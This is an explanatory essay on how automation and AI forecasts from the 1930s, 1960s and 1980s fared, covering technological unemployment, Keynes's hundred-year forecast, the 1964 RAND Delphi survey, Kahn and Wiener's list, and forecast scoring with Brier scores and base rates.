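# How predictions of automation and artificial intelligence from the 1930s, 1960s and 1980s turned out, and what they imply for current claims

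## Three periods of predictions and how a prediction is scored

Automation means using machines to do work that people used to do. People have feared for centuries that it would leave them without jobs. In the United States, this fear has peaked several times in the last hundred years, notably in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1980s. From the 1960s on, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also predicted machines that would match human thought. Similar claims about AI are common in 2026. Does a history of failed predictions count against the current ones, and if so, by how much?

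### The three periods

The alarm of the 1930s began before the Depression. In 1927, when unemployment stood at 3.9%, US Secretary of Labor James Davis gave a speech about machines and lost jobs, according to Conversable Economist's blog post *Automation and Job Loss: The Fears of 1927* (2016). A year later the economist Sumner Slichter wrote of a new "technological" unemployment that he expected to be permanent. Küsters and Schneider's *What is Technological Unemployment?* (2025) concludes that he probably coined the term. Electric power had spread quickly through factories between 1910 and 1930. It let managers place each machine where the work needed it instead of around a central drive, so they needed fewer porters to carry parts, according to Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith's *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (2022). On farms, where about a quarter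 of employed Americans still worked in 1932, tractors were replacing horses and hired hands. During the Depression, unemployment reached 24.9% in 1933, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1932 to date*. The British economist John Maynard Keynes had by then taken up Slichter's term. The boldest claims came from the Technocrats, a group around the engineer Howard Scott. They held that half of the 12 to 14 million jobless would stay jobless even if factories returned to their 1929 output, as Time's *Technocrats* reported. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* estimates that their clubs had perhaps 250,000 members by early 1933.

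Computers and numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program instead of a machinist's hand, prompted the alarm of the 1960s. A recession ran from April 1960 to February 1961, and unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961. Conversable Economist (2014) quotes a *Time* article from February 1961 on "The Automation Jobless". Journalists, social scientists and policymakers debated automation, and a national commission reported on it in 1966. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky expected machines to match human intellect within about a generation. Only about 16,000 computers were in use by the middle of the decade, when the debate suddenly stopped, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Unemployment fell from an average of 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969.

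By the early 1980s microprocessors had put a computer on a chip, making it cheap to build reprogrammable controllers into machines. Levitan and Johnson's *The future of work* (1982), published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, reported that the number of robots in manufacturing nearly quadrupled between 1979 and 1981. The article was sceptical but included more dramatic predictions by others, such as two British authors' prediction that work would collapse as a social institution. The economist Wassily Leontief argued in the same year that past experience was no longer a safe guide. He thought human labour would probably lose its place as the main factor of production, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss: Leontief in 1982* (2016). AI companies were selling expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules from human specialists to narrow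 tasks. US unemployment averaged 9.7% in 1982 and had fallen to 5.3% by 1989.

In each period, alarm about automation was loud when work was scarce. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, observe that such worries have often surfaced when economic growth was flagging. The unemployment rate is therefore poor evidence for either side, because it rises in a slump and falls in a recovery regardless of what machines do. The 24.9% rate in 1933 did not prove the Technocrats right, and the later fall does not by itself prove that nobody had lost a job to machines.

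### Capability, adoption and effect

Predictions about automation come in three kinds. A capability claim concerns what a machine will be able to do, an adoption claim how widely people will use it, and an effect claim what that use will do to jobs or society. Forecasters often conflate them, and Levitan and Johnson's article is largely an attempt to separate them. A Carnegie-Mellon study had estimated that existing robots could technically perform nearly 7 million factory jobs, a third of manufacturing employment. Yet buyers were purchasing fewer than 10,000 robots a year, in a labour force of more than 100 million. Joseph Engelberger, who ran the country's largest robot maker, estimated that replacing just 5% of blue-collar workers in the Western industrial countries would require investing $3 billion a year for the next 40 years. A professional group polled 100 makers and users of robots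 and concluded that robots would replace about 440,000 workers by 1990, and that employers would retrain all but 5% of them.

The numerically controlled machine tool shows how much the three can differ. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first one in the early 1950s for the US Air Force, to cut helicopter rotor parts more precisely than skilled machinists readily could. Someone who predicted in 1950 that a machine would soon do this work would have been right, but badly wrong to add that such machines would fill metalworking shops within twenty years. They went on sale in 1955, and in 1983 they still made up only 4.7% of the machine tools in US metalworking, according to *CIM Diffusion* (Tchijov, 1987). Price was a large part of the reason, since the average numerically controlled metal-cutting machine in the mid-1980s cost 13 times as much as an ordinary one.

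Boustan and colleagues followed the spread of these tools from 1970 to 2010. The industries most exposed to them cut production workers. But in the most exposed local labour markets, other manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers hired enough men to offset all the jobs lost in metalworking, and total employment among women rose. A prediction that the tools would cause mass unemployment would have been wrong even after adoption had caught up.

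An effect claim is the hardest of the three to get right, because it depends on the other two being right and on further judgments as well. Küsters and Schneider recount that in 1932 the economist Harry Jerome listed what a forecaster must judge: which technologies will emerge, how they will affect productivity, how much of the gain will turn into displaced workers, and how many of those workers will end up unemployed. If a forecaster is 80% sure of each judgment, given that the earlier ones are right, the probability that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A long run of failed effect claims is therefore weak evidence about capability claims, since the error may have come at any later step.

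### What makes a prediction scorable

To score a prediction, a judge needs a clear event, a date and a probability. Few of the old predictions include all three. A 1980 survey by a society of manufacturing engineers predicted that robots would replace 20% of existing jobs in the car industry by 1985. A judge can mark that right or wrong, but it gives no probability. A vice president of Xerox expected automation to have "affected" 20 to 30 million office jobs by 1990. That prediction has a date and a number, but "affected" is too vague to define a clear event, since it arguably covers an office worker with a new word processor. Even when the event seems clear, the result can depend on the measure. In Tchijov's figures, numerically controlled machines made up about 6% of the machine tools produced by number of units and 45% by value, so a prediction that "most new machine tools will be automatic"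 would be far off by units and nearly right by value.

Where forecasters do state probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. In the form that the University of Virginia Library, in *A Brief on Brier Scores*, sets out, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not:

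$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* the stated probability and *o* the outcome. Take a forecaster who gives 90% to two events, of which only one happens:

- The event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- The event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The average is 0.41. Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so the confident forecasts did worse. Forecasters also get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Brier designed the score this way because earlier methods of scoring weather forecasts had tempted forecasters to announce something other than what they believed in order to score better.

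A related idea is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 90% of the events they give a 90% chance will happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) checked this for 85 forecasts of rain. When forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they were much too confident.

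Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who knew only this base rate and forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish the rainy occasions from the dry ones. On Brier's original scale, which counts both rain and no rain and so runs from 0 to 2, that forecast scores 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, an improvement of about 55%.

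The comparison with the base rate matters more when the event is rare. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) warns against comparing Brier scores across different samples, because part of the score depends only on how common the event is. For an event that happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% will score about 0.05, which looks very good but takes no skill. Somebody who had dismissed every warning of mass unemployment since 1927 might also have an excellent score, even if they could not recognise an exception.

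A base rate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. The choice is fairly easy for rain, but it is what most of the argument about automation is over. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, doubts the latest alarm about automation because of a series of earlier ones, so his reference class is past alarms. Someone else might look at machines that could do most of the tasks in a trade and count how often the trade survived. That base rate could be very different, and neither class is obviously wrong.

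### What "technological unemployment" means

The wording of the predictions also makes them hard to score. Technological unemployment is, roughly, the loss of work caused by new machines or methods, but writers differ on whether they mean one trade or the whole economy, and a short spell or a lasting one. Küsters and Schneider searched twelve leading economics journals and found 153 articles that use the term, 20 of which they set aside as not substantive. Of the remaining 133, 85 (64%) did not define the term, and most of the others defined it in only a few words. Half gave no indication of scale, and 95 gave none of duration.

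Despite this vagueness, economists appeared to agree that technological unemployment was possible in theory. Writers stated or implied this in 97 of the articles and denied it in only four. Far fewer articles, 36, included the claim that it had actually happened. Küsters and Schneider suspect that the apparent consensus may rest on a misunderstanding, with people agreeing to the same phrase but meaning different things by it. In an extreme case, the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1939 that cyclical unemployment is technological unemployment, because in his theory innovation drives the business cycle, so any recession would confirm the prediction under his definition.

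In the machine tool case, whether a prediction of technological unemployment came true depends on how the term is defined. Metalworking industries shed production workers but local employment as a whole did not fall, so the prediction was right if the term covers a single sector and wrong if it means a rise in the overall unemployment rate. The result also depends on how long someone must be out of work to count. A machinist who finds a job in a plastics factory after eight months without work would be technologically unemployed under one definition but not another.

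Küsters and Schneider propose keeping a broad definition of technological unemployment, as displacement by new technology or methods without immediate re-employment, and adding labels for scale and duration. "Permanent aggregate technological unemployment" means a lasting fall in the overall demand for labour, while "impermanent occupational" covers a trade whose members lose their work and later find other jobs or leave the labour force. They distinguish both from a "post-work" world, in which people work less because they have grown rich enough not to need to. These labels make some old predictions much easier to judge. The 3.5% unemployment rate in 1969 is strong evidence against forecasts of permanent aggregate unemployment for that decade, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what had happened to machinists.

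## Lists of technology forecasts checked against what happened

Checking every prediction on a list is a fairer test of past forecasters than choosing quotations, which can make them look foolish or brilliant. Wise (1976) did this in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* for predictions that Americans made in that period about new technologies and their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, so always predicting no change would not have been much more accurate.

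Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. This is to be expected if a prediction about effects fails whenever any of the several judgments behind it is wrong.

In Wise's sample, general technical knowledge had at best a weak connection with accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field had no connection. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found something similar for political and economic forecasts with stated probabilities. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reports that in his data, for events mostly three to five years ahead, experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average, and non-experts' by about 14.

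### Thirteen inventions in 1937

In the summer of 1937 President Roosevelt released *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a study of how new inventions would affect American society. The sociologist William Ogburn of the University of Chicago had directed it for the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body. It ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. Ogburn thought that roads were narrow and cities badly planned because governments had failed to foresee the car, and he wanted them to anticipate the next inventions better.

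His method relied on how slowly inventions spread. The committee studied 19 of the most useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, an invention took 24 years to go from the first working model or patent to practical use, 14 more to reach commercial success and 12 more to reach important use, according to a 1937 newspaper feature, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*. If new inventions took as long, most of the technologies that would matter in the 1950s and 1960s already existed in 1937, and a forecaster only had to identify them.

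The committee picked out thirteen for immediate study:

- the mechanical cotton picker
- air conditioning
- plastics
- the photoelectric cell
- artificial fibres made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission
- the automobile trailer
- gasoline made from coal
- steep-flight aircraft, which need little or no runway
- tray agriculture, which grows crops without soil

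By a rough count, nine of these became important. Television, air conditioning, plastics and synthetic rubber were common within about 25 years, and cotton farmers took up the mechanical picker after the Second World War. Fax machines did not become common in offices until the 1980s. Gasoline from coal never became a significant fuel in the United States, and tray agriculture remained a niche. This is a good record, but the test was fairly easy, since the committee was choosing among existing inventions and did not have to give a date for any of them.

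The same method explains why the list left out the computer, the nuclear reactor, the jet engine and antibiotics, all of which were in use within ten years. The computer is the most striking omission because the committee knew about its main component, the electron tube. The newspaper feature calls the tube the greatest invention of the century, and describes photoelectric cells opening doors for waitresses and picking faulty tin cans off a belt. It mentions mathematical calculation last in a list of further uses, after timing horse races. In 1946 engineers in Philadelphia unveiled ENIAC, an electronic computer with about 18,000 tubes.

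The committee's statements about effects are harder to judge. Ogburn asked whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus workers into northern and western cities, and warned that its influence on Black southerners might be catastrophic. Millions of Black southerners did move to those cities over the next three decades, but many left for wartime factory jobs before the machine arrived, so it is less clear that Ogburn was right about the cause. The committee also wrote that air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities within a generation, which no outcome could contradict.

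It was more careful about unemployment than the Technocrats had been. It expected inventions to destroy some jobs and create new industries, and thought machines would only partly determine unemployment in the next boom. Even with no new machines, output would have to rise above its 1929 level to employ a growing workforce.

### The RAND survey of 1964

The RAND Corporation, a think tank that began as the research arm of the US Air Force, tried a more systematic method than a single committee. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of these were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation,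 space, war prevention and weapons.

For most events, the organisers worked out the year by which each respondent thought there was a 50% chance of its having happened. They reported the median and the range that held the middle half of the answers, and asked people who disagreed with the majority to give their reasons. These are some of the dates from the automation panel:

| Event | Median | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
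|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread automatic decision-making at management level | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Too vague to date |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Not yet |
| International agreements that guarantee everyone an economic minimum, thanks to automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 | Not yet |

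The panel also expected the automation of office work and services to displace 25% of the workforce, with a median forecast date between 1974 and 1979. American offices were still adding clerical staff at the end of the 1970s, but it is unclear from the forecast's wording whether someone who moved to a new office job would count as displaced.

Gordon and Helmer worded the IQ item three ways. They first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half now ran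 from 1984 to 2000. No machine could do this in 2000, so the whole of the narrower range was too early.

Dalkey, one of Delphi's developers at RAND, reported in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (1967) that the group's median moved towards the truth more often than not on almanac questions, where he could look up the answer. On long-range forecasts he could say only that opinions converged. Even on the almanac questions, it was unclear how much people learned from each other. In one experiment, a control group answered twenty questions twice without seeing anybody else's replies, and its second answers were as accurate as those of a group that had received feedback.

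The panels were less certain than their median dates suggest. On average, the middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as the event lay in the future. For an event expected in 2000, that range was roughly 1988 to 2024. Respondents also gave the years by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, and these were typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% years. At that ratio, a 50% date of 1990 for the IQ machine implies a 90% date of about 2011, which was still too early, but by much less.

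Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third of them expected social upheaval, while the majority thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. The panel rated new types of employment and retraining as the most promising countermeasures, and laws to protect household and service jobs as the least promising. Gordon and Helmer went further in their own commentary. They thought an automated economy might need only the most able people to manage it, and most of the population might become "economically useless".

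*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, checked 61 forecasts from the survey. Only about 16% passed, the lowest rate for any document from which the study checked more than 15 forecasts. To pass, a forecast's timing error generally could not exceed 30% of the time between when it was made and the date it predicted. A forecast made in 1964 for 1984 therefore had to come true between 1978 and 1990.

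The survey looks much better if a forecast counts as correct whenever the event eventually happened. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a RAND retrospective, gives the survey no score but lists artificial organs, oral contraceptives, automatic translators and robots that eliminate some jobs among its successes. Automatic translation did arrive, but Gordon and Helmer's summary had forecast that it would be improving worldwide communication by 1984, decades before most people could use it. Experts seem to be better at predicting whether something will happen than when, a pattern that was common in a larger comparison of forecasting methods. Fye (2013) found that expert forecasts produced the highest number of events that eventually happened, although quantitative methods were more accurate overall.

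Some of the survey's forecasts were far off by any standard. The panels expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. They also expected a world population of about 8 billion in 2100, but it had nearly reached that by 2020.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

The most famous list appeared in *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967, three years after the RAND survey. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute. The list contains a hundred technical innovations that he and Wiener called "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century.

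Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to grade the hundred forecasts independently. Grades of 1 ("Bingo") and 2 ("Okay") meant that the innovation had materialised, and the other grades were 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as correct if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 passed. The best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. The forecasts with the worst grades included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

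Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Suppose this means that they gave each item a 90% chance. Their Brier score is then:

$$\frac{45 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 55 \times (0.9-0)^2}{100} = \frac{0.45 + 44.55}{100} = 0.45$$

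Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, much better. Nearly all of the difference comes from overconfidence. A forecaster with the same hits and misses who said 45% every time would have scored just under 0.25.

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, found it somewhat hard to imagine that the two men really meant this, given how radical and specific many of the items are (*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, 2016). They might have meant only that 90 to 95 of the hundred had a "great likelihood", which could be anything from about 65% to 90%. They would still have been overconfident, though less so. Even with a probability of 65% for every item, the Brier score would be 0.29.

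The next list in the book persuaded Muehlhauser. After the hundred, Kahn and Wiener listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If everything on this second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83%.

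This argument is reasonable, but it depends on reading a loose phrase precisely, and two authors who were not trying to be precise could easily have let the two lists overlap. They still look overconfident under somewhat generous assumptions, however. Suppose they endorsed only 90 of the items, gave each of those the minimum probability of 83%, and gave the other ten no chance. They should still have expected about 75 hits, but they got 45.

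Kahn and Wiener may not have been forecasting at all. Kahn belonged to the Commission on the Year 2000, which had asked him for the work behind the book. The commission's report, *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), describes its aim as suggesting "alternative futures" more than predicting. Kahn and Wiener also denied trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser takes this denial to cover the book's broad scenarios but not its list of innovations. The list's title calls the innovations "very likely", so it is hard to read the list as anything but predictions.

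Accuracy varied widely between fields. When Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine groups, about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, and no other group did better than 50%. Albright suggested trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as a possible reason. If computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, a forecaster can estimate when a given use will become affordable. There was no such trend for human hibernation, which required a discovery.

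Mullins's study offers some support for this. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, against 16% for those based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey, so the gap may reflect that survey more than experts in general.

Albright's result counts against the view that people have always expected too much of computers. However, the computing items among the best-graded forecasts were about cheap communication and office use, not machine intelligence. The RAND panel's dates for machine intelligence were decades too early, and AI researchers' own dates have a separate record.

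### What counts as a hit

All of these percentages depend on how the forecasts were judged. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* and counted 12 (37.5%) as correct, while Albright's judges had counted about 45%. The two assessments used different samples and different rules. Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had materialised, while Mullins also failed forecasts that came true too early.

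The timing rule can give odd results. In 1975 NASA forecast which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the stations had had those antennas since 1972. For this and other reasons, Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the study, warned against drawing major conclusions from it.

Graders can disagree widely about the same forecaster, as they have about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A widely repeated claim is that 115 of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", a success rate of 86%. The programmer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that one article cited for this figure and put the rate at 7%. Differences between the two sets of predictions may explain some of the gap, but much of it must come from how generously they were graded.

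Luu thinks that Kurzweil tends to round up. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu put the actual rate at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil has better evidence on computing itself. *How My Predictions Are Faring* traces steady exponential growth in computing power per dollar back to the 1890 US census. A forecaster can be right about that trend and still be badly wrong about its effects on medicine or the economy.

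Small grading decisions also matter when there are few hits. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, but giving full instead of half credit for one prediction would have doubled that to 6%. Luu also left out everything Kaku said "may" happen, because such a statement is true whatever happens. A more lenient grader can produce a very different score. Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* to be "at least partly right", according to The Wilson Quarterly. That is a low bar, because few long predictions are wrong in every part.

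Luu disagrees with Wise about expertise. The better forecasters in his comparison, such as Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subject deeply, while the futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas to everything. But he took the futurists from an existing list and chose the better forecasters from memory, already believing they had done well. Wise's finding does not have this problem, so it deserves more weight, although it may not hold for people forecasting products they are building.

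Muehlhauser's later review for Open Philanthropy found it hard to learn much of value from long-range forecasts, meaning those of ten years or more. Many are too vague to mark right or wrong. The RAND survey forecast a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The survey also forecast "high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a program that plays excellent chess but does nothing else. Gordon and Helmer themselves admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that they had asked for exact dates for things that were bound to happen gradually.

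Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. The people who made or paid for these forecasts rarely planned to check them, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

The lack of a comparison forecast is probably the most serious gap. Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan's predictions as 100% correct, but Caplan mainly bet against other people's rash predictions and made very conservative ones. Kahn and Wiener's 45 correct predictions may have taken more foresight, because their guesses were bolder. Testing this would require a 1967 poll of informed people on how likely each of the hundred innovations was, and Muehlhauser knew of no such poll.

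## Warnings of technological unemployment in the 1930s and the record that followed

The economist John Maynard Keynes was one of the few forecasters on these lists who gave both a number and a date. He did so in *Economic possibilities for our grandchildren* (1930), an essay that began as a talk in 1928, before the Great Depression.

### Keynes's hundred-year forecast

Keynes thought the pessimists around him had mistaken a painful adjustment for decline. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He reasoned mostly from compound interest. If the stock of capital grew by 2% a year, it would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was growing by more than 1% a year.

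This forecast has done well so far. Its range corresponds to growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. In Britain, output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, according to Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*. In the United States, it was roughly seven times its 1929 level by 2024, according to official figures. The forecast looks less accurate if the standard of living means that of a typical family. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, calculates that if the median American family's income kept growing at its 1947–2012 rate, it would grow only about three-and-a-half-fold in a century.

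Keynes did much worse on working hours. He expected people to share out the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", which comes to 780 hours a year. British men worked about 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. The average American working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970, then barely changed, at 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

It is debatable whether Keynes meant a fifteen-hour week as a forecast for 2030. He wrote that such a week "may" keep people contented once they had solved the economic problem. He thought they might solve it within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population, and neither condition held. Still, he clearly expected hours to fall a long way, and faster than before. The American week had shortened from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. If it had fallen by another 22 hours over the next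 century, it would have reached 25 by 2030. If it had fallen by the same proportion, it would have reached 32.

Keynes also predicted that his readers would hear a great deal about technological unemployment, which he defined as unemployment caused by finding ways to save labour faster than new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" but did not say how long the phase would last, which makes the prediction hard to judge. There was good reason to doubt him in 1938, though by 1948 he would probably have seemed right.

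### Why the working week stopped shrinking

Keynes was roughly right about where machines would save labour. He thought that within a lifetime, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the effort they then took. Farmers and farm labourers made up nearly half of American workers in 1870 and barely 1% by the time Friedman wrote. But people who left farming took full-time jobs in offices, shops and the professions instead of working the three-hour days Keynes had predicted.

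Economists disagree about why Keynes overestimated how much leisure people would take. In a chapter that Econlib discusses, Gary Becker and Luis Rayo argue that higher pay lets people afford more time off but also makes each hour off cost more in lost pay. They think the habits of British gentlemen misled Keynes. A gentleman living on inherited wealth loses no wages by taking the afternoon off, so only the first effect applies to him.

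Others point to new goods, advertising and the wish to keep up with the neighbours, or to work becoming safer and more pleasant. Friedman objects to the last explanation mainly because Americans had been moving from farms and dangerous factories into offices long before the 1970s, and hours kept falling while they did. The argument about pay has a similar problem, since wages had also been rising for generations.

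Friedman attributes the lack of extra leisure to inequality. The median family's income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3% a year afterwards, and the working week stopped shrinking at about the same time. Most families never received the income that Keynes expected them to turn into leisure. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* makes the same argument about the gains since the 1980s. This explanation fits the American dates well, but it implies that the people who did get richer should have cut their hours. In Britain, however, Crafts reports that highly educated men did more paid work in 2014 than in 1974, and that by 2014 they did more than men with little education.

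Crafts thinks that people took much of their leisure at the end of their lives. A 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 in 2011. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58%. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have predicted 53% if he had assumed a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw. People who expect a long retirement also have to save for it, which is a reason to keep working full weeks until then.

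This correction is useful, but it only partly vindicates Keynes. He made no lifetime forecast, so Crafts had to construct one. The 58% rise also includes time spent on housework, which men now do much more of. Leisure alone rose by about 42%, while Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected about 56%.

### The stronger warnings

Many Americans doubted that the phase would be temporary. The New York Times printed 13 articles with the phrase "technological unemployment" in the 1920s and 355 in the 1930s (Alexopoulos and Cohen, 2009, *The Media is the Measure*).

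William Green, the president of the American Federation of Labor, set out the unions' case to a congressional committee in 1930. The hearing record, *Unemployment in the United States*, includes these changes in American manufacturing:

| Decade | Output | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | +59% | +40% |
| 1909–1919 | +35% | +38% |
| 1919–1929 | +42% | −7% |

Output per worker had risen by 11% in the first twenty years and by about 52% in the next ten. Factories had shed 585,000 workers, while population growth had added more than five and a half million people who wanted wage work. In its written statement in *Unemployment in the United States*, the federation concluded that the country needed more than six million new jobs. It acknowledged that garages, hotels and barber shops were hiring, but thought they were hiring far too few people. In a study of 754 laid-off factory workers,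 only 15% had found work in these newer industries. *Unemployment in the United States* also records a congressman asking Green whether he would suppress inventions. Green, who did not oppose machines, answered that workers wanted a share of the gains and help for those who lost their jobs.

The federation's conclusion does not follow from its factory figures. If six million people had still lacked jobs in 1929, unemployment would have been about 12%. Later estimates put it at 3.2%, so most of the new workers had already found work outside the factories. The federation did report 9% unemployment in June 1929, but only among union members. Its figures implied that by 1940 factories would produce much more without hiring more people, and that other industries would not make up the difference.

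The Technocrats, a group led by Howard Scott, charted output, energy use and labour in American industries and extended the trends. They argued that machines running on cheap energy would need so few workers that wages could no longer buy what the machines produced, and the price system would break down. They wanted engineers to run the economy and energy certificates to replace money. They also claimed that half of the jobless would stay jobless if output returned to its 1929 level. This claim is easier to test, because it implies six to seven million unemployed, or about 12% to 14% of the labour force at the time.

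On the left, Corey's *The Decline of American Capitalism* warned of "disemployment", meaning that industry no longer absorbed more workers than it displaced. President Roosevelt and his Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, gave milder warnings. In 1935 Roosevelt said that a return to 1929 production would provide jobs for only about 80% of the unemployed, because machines had made industry much more efficient. Two years later Wallace wrote that many of the unemployed might never get jobs again.

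The most careful work came from the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the federal agency that gave public jobs to the unemployed. In December 1936 it set up a National Research Project to study how new industrial methods affected employment. Researchers surveyed more than 700 factories and collected the job histories of more than 20,000 workers.

The project's associate director, Irving Kaplan, doubted that anyone could separate the technologically unemployed from everyone else. In the Works Progress Administration's *The Research Program of the National Research Project* (1937), he imagined nine men who lose their jobs to a machine. The plant keeps two of them, one of whom displaces another worker. Others find new employers, open a grocery, peddle shoelaces, fall ill or go on holiday, and only one is still looking for work. Kaplan also asked about a mine that must either buy a coal-loading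 machine or close. The machine replaces some of the miners, but without it all of them would lose their jobs.

He did not think this made the question unanswerable for the economy as a whole. A new method reduces the labour needed for each unit of output, but it may also lead people to buy more. Unemployment rises if output grows too slowly to make up for both the labour saved and the growth in the number of people who want work. Roughly:

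$$\text{output growth} < \text{growth in output per worker} + \text{labour force growth}$$

This is a condition, not a forecast for 1940. Whether it would hold depended on what happened to total output, which no one could determine from the figures on machines alone.

### The record to 1948

These are the standard estimates of the US unemployment rate, in per cent, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives them:

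| Year | Rate | Year | Rate | Year | Rate | Year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3.2 | 1934 | 21.7 | 1939 | 17.2 | 1944 | 1.2 |
| 1930 | 8.7 | 1935 | 20.1 | 1940 | 14.6 | 1945 | 1.9 |
| 1931 | 15.9 | 1936 | 16.9 | 1941 | 9.9 | 1946 | 3.9 |
| 1932 | 23.6 | 1937 | 14.3 | 1942 | 4.7 | 1947 | 3.9 |
| 1933 | 24.9 | 1938 | 19.0 | 1943 | 1.9 | 1948 | 3.8 |

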